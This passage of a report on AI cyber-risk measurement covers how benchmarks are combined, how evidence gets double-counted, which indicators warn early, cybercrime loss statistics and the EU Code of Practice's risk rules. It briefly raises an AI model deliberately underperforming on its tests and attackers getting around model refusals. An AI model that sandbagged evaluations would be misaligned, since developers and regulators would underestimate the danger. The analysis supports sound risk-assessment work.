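They merged the rankings with a Borda count, a voting method that gives each task points for its position in every ranking and adds up the points. In this invented example with three tasks, the hardest task in each ranking gets three points and the easiest gets one.

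| Task | Difficulty score | Human time | Picking the easiest | Picking the hardest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 11 |

The final order is A, B, C, although two of the four rankings differ from it. The total doesn't show the gaps in difficulty between tasks, so C could be slightly harder than B or a hundred times harder.

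Like the five personas, the four rankings come from one language model, so they may share mistakes that adding up the points won't correct. The researchers therefore compared the result with human experts' rankings, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* reports a high correlation.

Even with a good difficulty ranking, a single level can't describe an AI that fails at most easy tasks but solves a few hard ones. The hardest BountyBench task that the coding agent in the previous section solved ranked 41st, but SaferAI's adjustment put the agent at level 14. Neither level reflects both the failures and the successes, and a criminal may need the agent to solve only one hard task.

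### One benchmark per risk factor

SaferAI matches each risk factor to either Cybench or BountyBench and combines the factors in its risk model, rather than merging the two benchmarks into one score. The drawback is that each factor's estimate depends on only one benchmark. If an AI's Cybench score jumped while its BountyBench score stayed the same, the estimated chance of getting into a company's network wouldn't change, even though Cybench includes tasks on web security.

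Using both benchmarks for every factor would require an expert estimating ten factors to give 250 best guesses instead of 50, because five levels on each benchmark make 25 combinations. A third benchmark would bring the total to 1,250. SaferAI suggests asking only about the combinations most likely to raise the risk, or using several scores to infer one underlying ability and asking experts about that.

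The choice of benchmark may also affect the size of experts' uplift estimates. In SaferAI's human study, these estimates rose more steeply from the easiest to the hardest task on BountyBench than on Cybench. The researchers suggest that BountyBench may be more relevant to the factors it informs, or that its five selected tasks may cover a wider range of difficulty. The best AI at the time solved about 60% of Cybench but only 12.5% of BountyBench, which suggests that BountyBench gets harder more quickly.

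A third possibility is that the steeper rise comes from the different factors that the two benchmarks informed, and has little to do with the benchmarks themselves. BountyBench informed the numbers of gangs and attempts, which have no upper limit. Cybench informed factors such as the chance that a victim pays, which AI may barely affect.

A check with SaferAI's LLM estimator gives some evidence against the first explanation. The researchers gave the estimator the same AI models' results on both benchmarks, and its uplift estimates differed by at most 3.6 percentage points. But the check covered only existing AI models, which were still failing most BountyBench tasks, and human experts might have answered differently.

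SaferAI suggests that a benchmark may be unsuitable if experts estimate little uplift even for its hardest tasks. Choosing benchmarks this way would be risky, because AI may not help much with the part of an attack that the benchmark covers. Researchers who kept replacing benchmarks until the estimates rose would bias the total upwards. A better test would be to have experts estimate the same factor with each benchmark, using tasks of similar difficulty.

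### A statistical index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, combine benchmarks using item response theory, a method that lets examiners compare students who took different tests. Their work underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index, published by the research organisation Epoch AI, which draws on 41 benchmarks. The index gives each AI model a capability, and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score is:

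expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

An AI model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. For example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model's capability has to rise by about 35 points to take its score from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 points on ARC-AGI.

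Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the available scores. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch places an AI model on it only if the model has at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near the extremes reveal little about a model's capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that, for the same reason, the method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, since few AI models have done well on them yet.

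A single number can summarise general ability fairly well. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) finds that one underlying dimension accounts for 79.4% of the variation in AI models' scores across a set of benchmarks. But that number could miss a dangerous specialised ability that shows up only in the remaining fifth of the variation.

Suppose an index uses 20 benchmarks with the same difficulty and a slope of 0.1, and only one of them tests hacking. An AI model scores 95% on hacking and 50% on everything else. Based on its hacking score alone, its capability would be 29 points above the benchmarks' difficulty. On the full index, it would be only one or two points above, close to a model that scored 50% on all 20. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may get low scores despite being very capable in their field.

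A separate index for each field reduces this problem. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the example of a model that scores 160 for mathematics and 155 overall, which means it does better at mathematics than on other benchmarks. A developer could treat a similar gap for hacking as a warning sign. However, Epoch scales its field indices to match the general one, so they can't show whether AI as a whole is improving faster in one field than in another.

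Even an index for a single field depends on which tests exist. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into an index, and most of them measure how well AI can build exploits. An attacker also has to find a weakness to exploit, and the index is a much weaker measure of how well AI can do that.

A single index works less well for measuring how safely AI models behave. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed 134 models on eight safety benchmarks and found that one dimension explained only 47% of the variation and fitted the data poorly. Three dimensions explained 77%. Two of these, how strictly a model refuses requests and how truthful it is, were almost unrelated. If a developer combined them into one key control indicator, a high score for truthfulness could mask weak refusals.

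### Averages and worst cases

*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a result can depend on the method of combining scores. Its public dashboard rates 18 AI models for safety, using 1,188 test items from 19 benchmarks. Each item is tested in four reworded versions and in one simulated work setting. The dashboard can average all five results, or average only the worst result for each item. Using the worst results lowers the models' scores by 14 to 37 points.

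Part of this drop occurs because each added version is another chance for an unsafe response, as when an attacker can try again. If a model responds safely to each version 90% of the time, and its responses are independent, it will respond safely to all five only 59% of the time. Worst-case scores are therefore comparable only when testers have tried equally hard to find failures. A human reviewer also judged that only 83% of a sample of rewritten items preserved the original harm, so some of the worst responses may be answers to a different question.

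The dashboard can also combine safety with capability. If *s* is the safety score, *c* is a general capability score and *w* is the weight on capability, the rating is:

rating = *s*^(1 − *w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*

In an invented example where a higher rating is better, model X scores 80 for safety and 60 for capability, while model Y scores 50 and 20. With no weight on capability, X rates higher, at 80 to Y's 50. With equal weights, Y rates higher, at 63 to X's 57, because it is less able to do harm. Users of the dashboard can see this change by moving a slider, but a regulator who saw only X's rating of 57 couldn't tell whether X needed better safeguards. The framework by Campos and colleagues avoids this problem by keeping risk indicators and control indicators separate.

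For capability tests, using the highest score as the combined indicator would prevent low scores in other areas from hiding a dangerous speciality. But running more tests will also produce more false alarms. If each of ten independent tests wrongly flags a harmless model 5% of the time, at least one will do so about 40% of the time.

### Capabilities that are dangerous together

Neither an average nor a maximum works well when an attack needs two capabilities. In a hypothetical example, an attacker relies on AI both to find a software flaw and to exploit it, and success at one is independent of success at the other.

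| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding the flaw | 50% | 90% |
| Chance of exploiting it | 50% | 10% |
| Average | 50% | 50% |
| Maximum | 50% | 90% |
| Chance of doing both | 25% | 9% |

A threshold of 60% on either test would flag model B and miss model A, although A is almost three times as likely to complete the attack. Both models have the same average. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) calls such averaging "fully compensatory", because strength in one capability makes up for weakness in another. But being excellent at finding flaws doesn't help an attacker who can't exploit them.

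The chance of both finding and exploiting a flaw is the right measure only for an attacker who needs help with both. A gang that already knows about a flaw needs help only with exploiting it, so model A is five times as useful to it as B. For a gang with a skilled exploit writer, which needs help only with finding flaws, B is more useful. No single formula suits all three attackers, which is a good reason to combine capabilities inside a risk scenario, as SaferAI does when it multiplies the chances of an attack's steps.

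### Missing results

Averaging the available tests assumes that a missing result would have matched the average of the others. Similarly, the Epoch index can give a model a general score without any hacking test, and its formula can then predict how the model would do on one. This prediction is reasonable for a typical model but could badly underestimate one that specializes in hacking.

Developers can also choose to publish only their best scores. Epoch AI reduces this bias by running its own evaluations and collecting results from independent leaderboards. No statistical method can make up for a missing test. SaferAI, for example, needed a social engineering benchmark for its phishing scenario, but none existed.

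### Counting the same evidence twice

Combining more results can also make a developer too confident. Suppose there is a 10% chance (odds of 1 to 9) that an AI model has a dangerous capability. The model then passes two tests, and each pass is four times as likely if the capability is present.

The first pass multiplies the odds by four, giving 4 to 9, or a 31% chance. If the second test is independent, the odds become 16 to 9, or 64%. If the second test only repeats the first, perhaps because it uses nearly the same tasks, the chance stays at 31%.

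| How much likelier the second pass is if the capability is present, given the first pass | Chance that the model has the capability |
|---|---|
| No likelier | 31% |
| Twice as likely | 47% |
| Four times as likely | 64% |

A developer that wrongly treated five passes as independent would be 99% sure that the model has the capability. If the last four passes only repeated the first, the correct probability would still be 31%.

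Double counting can also give false reassurance. Suppose the chance of the capability starts at 50% and the model fails two tests, with each failure four times as likely if the capability is absent. If the failures are independent, the chance falls to 6%. If both failures have the same cause, such as poor prompting, it falls only to 20%. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* warns that if testers fail to bring out an AI model's full abilities, every risk model will underestimate the danger at once. The same would happen if the AI model deliberately did badly on its tests.

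Two good hacking tests should give correlated scores because both measure hacking. The scores can lead to double counting when they agree for another reason, such as answers to both tests leaking into the training data. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews two earlier studies in which the average correlation between benchmarks was 0.56 and 0.73. Correlations this high make it unsafe to assume independence, but an analyst can't tell from them how much to discount a second result. That requires knowing how often models that pass the first test *without* having the dangerous capability also pass the second.

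### Combining different kinds of evidence

A Bayesian network can directly represent a shared cause of two test results. The analyst adds a variable for how well the testers brought out the model's abilities, with arrows to both tests. If the testers probably did a poor job, the model's failures on the two tests no longer count as separate reasons for reassurance.

SaferAI's networks use only benchmark scores as evidence about AI. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a January 2026 paper by researchers at Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, proposes networks that also use red-teaming, reports on criminals' activity and expert opinion. The researchers first state a threshold in words, which a model crosses if it changes attackers' methods rapidly or faster than defenders can keep up. They then break the threshold into variables with several possible states, and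 look for evidence about each variable.

Their example is phishing, where the outcome is whether an employee opens a malicious email, and the variables include how well AI writes and how well email filters work. Capability tests can inform the first variable, while red-teaming can show how easily attackers get around a model's refusals. The researchers also cite an experiment in which fully automated, personalised emails had a click-through rate of 54%, about the same as emails by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing.

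Where data are scarce, the researchers suggest treating an expert's opinion as a small imaginary dataset. Suppose an expert expects 20% of people to click, and is confident enough for that estimate to count as 10 observations. This is equivalent to 2 clicks from 10 emails. If a trial then finds 20 clicks from 40 emails, the combined estimate is 22 out of 50, or 44%. As more real data arrive, the expert's opinion matters less. A variable with no data keeps its original range of possibilities, so the gap stays visible instead of being hidden in an average.

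The network can also trace an intolerable outcome back to the variables most likely to have caused it, or show which variable would raise the risk most if it changed. But it needs regular updates, and its sources can be biased. Security companies, for instance, may exaggerate a threat to sell protection against it.

The Berkeley network is an illustration and doesn't estimate the current risk from phishing. The researchers found no standard method for turning evaluation results into probabilities. In the double-counting example, the network could prevent an analyst from counting a repeated result twice, but someone would still have to establish that a pass is four times as likely when the capability is present as when it is absent. If it were only twice as likely, two independent passes would raise the chance that the capability is present to only 31%.

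## Which indicators warn before harm and which record it afterwards?

A leading indicator moves before harm occurs, and a lagging indicator records harm afterwards. A developer can have an AI model's score on a hacking test before releasing it, but figures for the damage criminals did with the model may take more than a year to appear. The difference is one of degree. A rise in failed break-ins, for example, lags behind criminals' adoption of AI but may come before any serious damage.

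| Indicator | What it measures | When it is available | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend prediction | Likely abilities of future models | Months or years before the model exists | The trend may bend, or may not carry over to real attacks |
| Capability evaluation | What a model can do on set tasks | During training and before release | Test tasks are tidier than real ones |
| Uplift study | How much a model helps people | Often months after testing could begin | Volunteers differ from criminals |
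| Developer's logs | Attempts to misuse one company's models | During the misuse or soon after | Other companies' models and downloaded ones don't appear |
| Threat-intelligence report | How known attackers work | Weeks or months after an attack | Investigators see only some attacks |
| Incident record | Attacks that victims report | After the harm | Many victims never report |
| Loss figures | Money lost | Up to a year or more after the harm | The cause is usually unknown |

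Estimating harm from the indicators near the top of the table requires the most assumptions. To turn a trend into an estimate of next year's cybercrime losses, a modeller has to assume that the trend will continue, that test scores carry over to real networks, that criminals will get hold of the model, and that defenders won't keep up. A loss figure requires none of these assumptions, but it is available only after the losses have occurred.

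### Predictions from trends

The best-known trend in AI capability comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and gives the same tasks to AI agents. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which METR's fitted curve gives the model a 50% chance of success. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours for public models.

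A developer can extend such a trend to estimate when its models will cross a threshold, but forecasters have erred in both directions. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a forecaster considers a median guess of a 24-hour horizon for the end of 2026, made only a month earlier, too low. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that extrapolations are far too high for real work. Naam finds that, at an 80% success rate, they give horizons 33 times as long as the one OpenAI reports for its internal tasks and 41 times as long as Google's. Both could be right, because the forecaster was predicting performance on METR's tasks, while Naam is comparing such predictions with messier work.

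A developer trying to prepare safeguards in time needs to know how far these errors move the predicted date of crossing a threshold. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, that shift would move the date by about four months. A 33-fold gap would move it by 18 months, or by more if horizons on real work are growing more slowly, as Naam reports.

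Equal growth in an AI's time horizon can also reflect unequal gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore took a much smaller gain in ability than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

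### Screening models before release

Microsoft builds an early warning into its safety policy. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), a separate document from OpenAI's framework of the same name, requires a "leading indicator assessment" of any model that falls under frontier AI laws such as the EU AI Act. Microsoft tests six general abilities that it considers precursors of dangerous ones:

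- general reasoning
- scientific and mathematical reasoning
- reasoning over long texts
- spatial understanding
- autonomy, planning and tool use
- advanced software engineering

It runs these tests during and after initial training, after later training, before release, and at least every six months. A model that shows frontier capabilities gets a deeper assessment, in which testers look directly for dangerous capabilities and rate each one low, medium, high or critical.

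None of the six abilities is hacking or weapon-making, so a model with average general ability that is unusually good at hacking might not get the deeper assessment. Microsoft considers general benchmarks the most useful leading indicator for now, but intends to move towards testing dangerous capabilities directly as evaluations mature. Microsoft also doesn't specify in the framework which score triggers the deeper assessment. The score should probably be low, because a false alarm leads to some extra testing, while a miss could let a dangerous model be released without close examination.

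A benchmark qualifies for the screening only if the best models typically score below 70% on it. This rule keeps saturated tests out, but Microsoft has to keep replacing its benchmarks as a result, and a score of 60% on a new one can't be compared directly with 60% on the old one.

METR had a similar problem in May 2026, when it added a notice to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its page of results, warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The November update added much longer tasks, which are expensive to prepare because METR needs to know how long they take people. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost over $1 million. If each task took a month of full-time work, or about 160 hours, the total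 would be 16,000 hours, or roughly eight years of one person's working time.

Tasks that call for judgement are even harder to score, because no program can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two such tasks that METR tried. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newer models such as Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. But METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to stay hard to establish.

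A long cyberattack requires judgement, such as deciding which systems are worth reaching and when to lie low, as well as skills that a program can check. If AI improves at the checkable skills first, a hacking benchmark will give an early warning but overstate how close the danger is. The benchmark could later understate the danger if models improve at judgement after saturating it.

Uplift studies avoid some of this guesswork by measuring what people achieve with AI, but they take longer. The three-month study that GovAI's worm model requires would last for most of one doubling period at the current rate METR estimates. A negative result is especially easy to misread, because criminals can keep trying for longer than the volunteers did or wait for a better model.

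### Misuse in logs and threat reports

After release, a developer can look for misuse in its own records. Campos and colleagues note that indicators based on these records can be more closely related to real harm than test scores are. These indicators also require fewer assumptions, because the attackers are real and have already chosen to use AI.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that it had detected hackers using Claude to attack about thirty organisations, and that they had broken into a few. It believed the Chinese state was sponsoring them. No benchmark could have shown that a capable group was willing to hand this work to an AI model. But a report like this doesn't show how many of the break-ins the group would have managed without the model, which a modeller needs to know to estimate uplift.

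The number of cases a developer finds also depends on how hard it looks. Suppose 500 criminals use a model one year and the developer catches 20% of them, or 100. The next year only 300 use it, but better monitoring catches 40%, or 120. The count has risen by 20% even though 40% fewer criminals used the model. To interpret the count, the developer needs an estimate of its detection rate, which it could get by having testers pose as criminals and seeing what share of them its monitoring catches.

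A fall in recorded misuse can also mislead, because criminals whose accounts a developer closes may move to a rival's model or download one and run it privately, where no developer keeps logs. Threat-intelligence reports, in which security companies and government agencies describe attackers' methods, can fill part of this gap because investigators work from the victims' systems and the attackers' tools. But investigators may be unable to tell whether a person or an AI model wrote a piece of malware or a convincing email.

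### Recorded losses from cybercrime

The FBI collects complaints about internet crime, mostly from Americans. It recorded $16.6 billion in losses for 2024. FOX 7 Austin's *Crypto fraud tops FBI's annual crime report as Americans lose billions* (2026) gives the 2025 total as $20.9 billion, from just over a million complaints.

These figures leave out most of the damage. Lukošiūtė, Halstead and Righetti (2026) estimate in *Global Cybercrime Damages* that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* divides the total into about $200 billion in direct losses to individuals, $200 billion in losses and response costs for businesses, and $100 billion in additional spending on defence. The researchers based the loss estimates on surveys, which also reach victims who never contacted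 the police.

| Figure | Amount | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| FBI, 2024 | $16.6 billion | Losses in complaints |
| FBI, 2025 | $20.9 billion | Losses in complaints |
| Lukošiūtė and colleagues | $500 billion a year | Worldwide losses, response and defence |

The FBI's total for 2025 is only about 4% of the global estimate, but under-reporting explains just part of the gap, since the global estimate covers many more countries and includes defence spending. A weakness of the global estimate, as Anterola and colleagues explain, is that it was scaled up from a British survey of businesses and an American survey of individuals. Another is that it excludes costs that are hard to measure, such as stolen intellectual property and damage to reputations.

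*Cybercrime Statistics Worldwide* (Cybersecurity Ventures, 2026) repeats the company's often-quoted prediction of $10.5 trillion in damage for 2025. That is much larger than the $500 billion figure, and it includes some costs that the smaller figure leaves out. But the company has been "compounding upward" from $3 trillion in 2015, so its figure is a trend prediction, even when people cite it as a record of harm, and it can't be used to tell whether AI has changed anything.

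Reported ransomware losses are especially incomplete. Security Point Break (2026) reports that the FBI received more than 3,600 ransomware complaints in 2025, with losses of $32.3 million, or about $9,000 per complaint. SaferAI's ransomware model, described earlier, assumes $815,000 in damage per successful attack on a smaller business. Some of the complaints may concern failed attacks or very small victims, but the FBI also warns that many victims leave out lost business, downtime and repair costs, which account for most of the damage in SaferAI's model.

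For AI risk, the harder problem is finding the cause of harm. The FBI's 2025 report was the first to include a section on AI-related scams. Security Boulevard's *Cyber Fraud Cost Americans $17 Billion in 2025, AI Scams Make List* (2026) reports that these scams accounted for 22,364 complaints and almost $893 million in losses, about 4% of all reported losses. These figures could understate AI's role, because a victim may not notice that AI wrote a message or cloned a voice, but they could also overstate uplift, because some of the scammers would have succeeded without AI.

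Total reported losses rose by 26% between 2024 and 2025. Even if all of the $893 million were new in 2025, it would explain only about a fifth of that rise. The rest could reflect more crime, more reporting, higher losses per victim, or undetected use of AI. The data describe victims better than they describe attackers' tools. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* puts losses among people over 60 at $7.7 billion, up 37%, which would account for about half of the total increase.

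GovAI points out that a 20% rise in global damage, or $100 billion a year, would cross commonly cited thresholds for severe harm. The uncertainty in the total is several times larger than that increase. Repeating the same surveys every year would help, because many of their errors would stay the same and cancel out in year-to-year comparisons. But a government that waited for a clear rise would act only after severe harm had occurred, and would still have to work out how much of it was due to AI.

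The delay matters more when AI is improving quickly. The FBI's 2025 figures came out in April 2026, about 15 months after the earliest crimes they cover. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about eighteenfold in 15 months.

### Harms too rare to wait for

Cybercrime happens often enough to leave a record, but a catastrophic cyberattack on the US power grid has no recorded precedent. In GovAI's *Threat Modeling* series, Matthew van der Merwe (2026) examines whether AI could enable one. It would have to cut power to around 100 million people for roughly a week, about 10,000 times as much disruption as any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused.

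A record without such an attack is weak evidence that the risk is low. If the chance of an attack were 5% per year, there would still be a 60% chance of ten years without one. Showing with 95% confidence that the yearly chance was below 1% would take about 300 years without an attack, with the risk constant throughout.

Stelling and colleagues argue that other industries improved gradually by studying their accidents, but that an irreversible or global harm may leave no chance to learn from it. Near misses can provide some of the missing evidence. Judged only by its $1 billion in losses, the WannaCry worm was a moderate event, but the way it spread before its kill switch stopped it was a warning about much worse ones.

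### Using late evidence to correct early warnings

Developers can act on the indicators that warn before harm and use those that record it afterwards to correct the risk model behind the early warnings. The thresholds for real incidents that Campos and colleagues suggest would work this way.

In an invented example, a developer's risk model predicts that once an AI model scores 60% on a hacking benchmark, criminals will make 200 serious attempts a month to misuse it. The developer can accept 20 successes a month, so before release it installs safeguards that stop 90% of attempts. Three months later, it logs 600 attempts a month, and 60 succeed even though the safeguards still stop 90%. To get back to 20, the developer has to stop about 97%, and it should lower the score at which the next model needs this level of protection. It learned this from the number of attempts, an intermediate step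 between the benchmark score and the harm, before anyone had added up the losses.

Overestimates in the risk model are harder to correct than underestimates. If the developer acts on an early warning and little harm follows, the warning may have been false or the safeguards may have worked. Loss figures look the same in both cases, but the logs can help distinguish them. 600 blocked attempts suggest a real threat, while five suggest that the risk model overestimated criminals' interest, provided the monitoring would have caught any others. To make this comparison, the developer has to write down before release how many attempts it expects and what share its safeguards should stop.

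Under its framework, Microsoft screens models early, monitors them for abuse after release, and reviews its policies after serious incidents. But the framework doesn't specify how many incidents, or of what kind, would make the company lower the score that triggers a deeper assessment. A developer could set the number of incidents in advance, as it does capability thresholds. The number could be lower for attacks on power grids than for ordinary fraud, because after a grid attack the developer may not get a second chance to correct the model.

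## What does the EU Code of Practice require?

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commits developers to estimate the probability and severity of harm from their most advanced AI models, and to proceed only if the risk is acceptable. It doesn't require them to express the risk or the acceptable limit as a number.

The Commission published the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* in July 2025. Its rules on risk are in the Safety and Security chapter, which Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted as independent experts. The vice-chairs included Marta Ziosi and Markus Anderljung, who had both co-written research criticising companies' capability thresholds for having no clear link to risk.

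### Which models and risks it covers

The chapter applies to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", the AI Act's term for models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. In a statement accompanying the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs wrote that they had assumed the chapter would cover only about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the training threshold within a few years, and suggested that the Commission raise it or explore capability-based thresholds.

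Signatories must assess four specified risks for every covered model:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- cyber offence, meaning "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks"
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

They must also look for other systemic risks, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights.

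These definitions affect which risk models a developer needs. An AI model contributes to the cyber risk if, for example, it "significantly" lowers the barriers for attackers, but the Code gives no figure for "significantly". In SaferAI's nine scenarios, AI increased harm most in phishing by amateurs, who send altered invoices to small businesses. A developer could argue that this attack isn't "sophisticated" and leave the scenario out.

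### Its legal standing

Article 55 of the AI Act legally requires developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate the models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Code is a voluntary way to show compliance, and developers that don't sign it must show compliance by other means.

Signing the Code doesn't guarantee that a developer is complying with the law, because even following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance", according to its opening page. According to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, the Code also affects companies that haven't signed, because the Commission draws on it when judging their alternative ways of complying.

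### Model evaluations

Before releasing a model, a signatory has to complete a full risk assessment. The signatory first identifies the risks and writes scenarios for each one, in whatever number and detail are "appropriate". It also gathers information that doesn't depend on the model, such as records of past incidents, forecasts and expert opinion.

Measure 3.2 requires "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations". Benchmarks, red-teaming and uplift studies qualify, but the testing must include an open-ended search for unexpected behaviour. Testers must draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the relevant attackers could. The Code suggests that 20 business days is long enough for most evaluations. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already judged safe or the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

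The Code requires evaluations to have "external validity", which it defines as being suitably calibrated for use as a proxy for the model's behaviour outside the test. A key risk indicator (KRI) is similar, but it is a proxy for risk, which depends on more than the model's behaviour. A developer may demonstrate external validity by documenting how the test differs from real conditions, without comparing the test's results with real attacks.

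### Risk modelling and estimation

Measure 3.3 requires the developer to "use at least state-of-the-art risk modelling methods", build on its scenarios, and take into account the information it has gathered. The glossary defines risk modelling as a structured process for specifying the pathways by which a risk might materialise. A written account of how a gang would use an AI model to attack a hospital could meet that definition without including any probabilities.

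Measure 3.4 requires the developer to estimate both the probability and the severity of harm, which most companies' policies did not require when Stelling and colleagues reviewed them. But the estimates "may be quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative". The Code's examples are a single rating such as "moderate", a pair of ratings such as "unlikely" and "high", and a percentage range paired with a range of damage in euros.

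Two developers can give the regulator the same risk ratings in words even when their underlying estimates differ greatly. Suppose both report that a serious cyberattack is "unlikely" and its impact would be "high". One means a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of $1 billion in damage, and the other means a 1 in 20 chance per year of $10 billion. Their expected harms are $1 million and $500 million a year.

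The developer also has to compare the model's risk when safeguards are in place with its risk when testers have fully drawn out its abilities. This could help show how much the safeguards reduce the risk. The Code doesn't require a baseline without AI, so a developer can report the model's risk without estimating uplift.

### Acceptance criteria and the decision to proceed

Measure 4.1 requires signatories to define "systemic risk tiers" for each of the four specified risks. Every set of tiers must meet three conditions:

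1. The tiers are "defined in terms of model capabilities", and may also use risk estimates or other metrics.
2. They are "measurable".
3. At least one tier is higher than the model has reached.

For other systemic risks, a developer may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

The developer must explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable, and justify how this *ensures* that they are. The overall risk is difficult to judge from verbal ratings because, unlike with expected harms, there is no obvious way to add up ratings such as "unlikely" and "moderate".

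The decision must include a safety margin that allows for the possibility that the model may become more capable after the assessment, that the assessment may be wrong, and that attackers may get around the safeguards. When judging how wrong the assessment may be, the developer should consider the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", so a company whose past estimates were too low would have reason to use a larger margin. The Code doesn't set a minimum margin.

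Under Measure 4.2, signatories "will only proceed" with developing, releasing or using a model if they have determined that its risks are acceptable. Otherwise they must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and if necessary restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The halting rule in the framework by Campos and colleagues also covers both development and release. Measure 4.2 has no exception for signatories whose competitors are close behind.

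| Part of the assessment | What the Code accepts |
|---|---|
| Risk scenarios | A description, in "appropriate" number and detail |
| Risk model | A structured account of pathways to harm, with or without numbers |
| Probability and severity | Both required, in words or numbers |
| Risk tiers | Must be measurable and based on capability |
| Date of reaching the next tier | An estimate, which may be a range or a probability distribution |
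| Safety margin | Must be "appropriate" |
| Maximum acceptable risk | No numerical limit required |

The Code is therefore stricter about measuring capability than about measuring risk. It requires developers to forecast when their models will reach the next tier, but not to state how much harm they expect at that tier.

### How the Code's terms compare with KRIs and KCIs

The Code doesn't use the terms KRI and KCI, but it has rough equivalents:

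| Code of Practice | Closest risk-management term | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic risk tier | KRI threshold | Capability alone can define a tier |
| Acceptance criteria | Risk tolerance | The tiers themselves can serve as the criteria |
| Safeguards required at each tier | KCI threshold | A general description is enough |

The second difference matters most because the Code counts a tier as a type of acceptance criterion. A capability threshold can therefore replace the risk tolerance from which Campos and colleagues would derive it.

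In the earlier invented example, a company whose model scored 60% on a hacking benchmark had to stop 75% of attackers to stay within its risk tolerance. A signatory could set a tier at 60%, promise "strong safeguards" above it and describe the remaining risk as low. If those safeguards stopped only half of attackers, the risk would be twice as high as if they stopped 75%, but its tiers wouldn't show the difference.

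The Code can also be read more strictly, as requiring a risk model behind each tier. The glossary defines tiers as corresponding to "a certain level of systemic risk", and it is hard to see how a developer could justify the claim that a benchmark score ensures acceptable risk without a model connecting the two. The Code also requires signatories to interpret its measures in light of their purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risk. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, could use these points to reject tiers without a risk model. It would be harder for the Office to insist on numerical estimates, because Measure 3.4 expressly allows estimates without numbers.

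Some of the Code's requirements resemble KCIs more closely than others. Signatories must make their safeguards against misuse "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" and test how well they work, but they don't have to set a maximum rate of successful bypasses. The requirements for protecting a model from theft are much more specific. At a minimum, a signatory's security goal must cover malicious insiders and outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. Such groups resemble the OC3 gangs in SaferAI's ransomware model, and this minimum is the closest the Code comes to a KCI threshold common to all signatories.

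However, the security rules exempt a model if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. As open models improve, developers can stop protecting increasingly dangerous models. A thief would gain little by stealing an exempt model when a more capable one can be downloaded, but that doesn't show that the total risk is acceptable.

The Code sets stricter conditions for letting developers skip parts of the assessment when a model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The earlier model must have gone through the full process or been on the market before the Code was published. The developer must also know it well, which will usually rule out a competitor's closed model. These conditions make it harder for a series of small increases in risk to go unexamined.

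### What counts as "state of the art"

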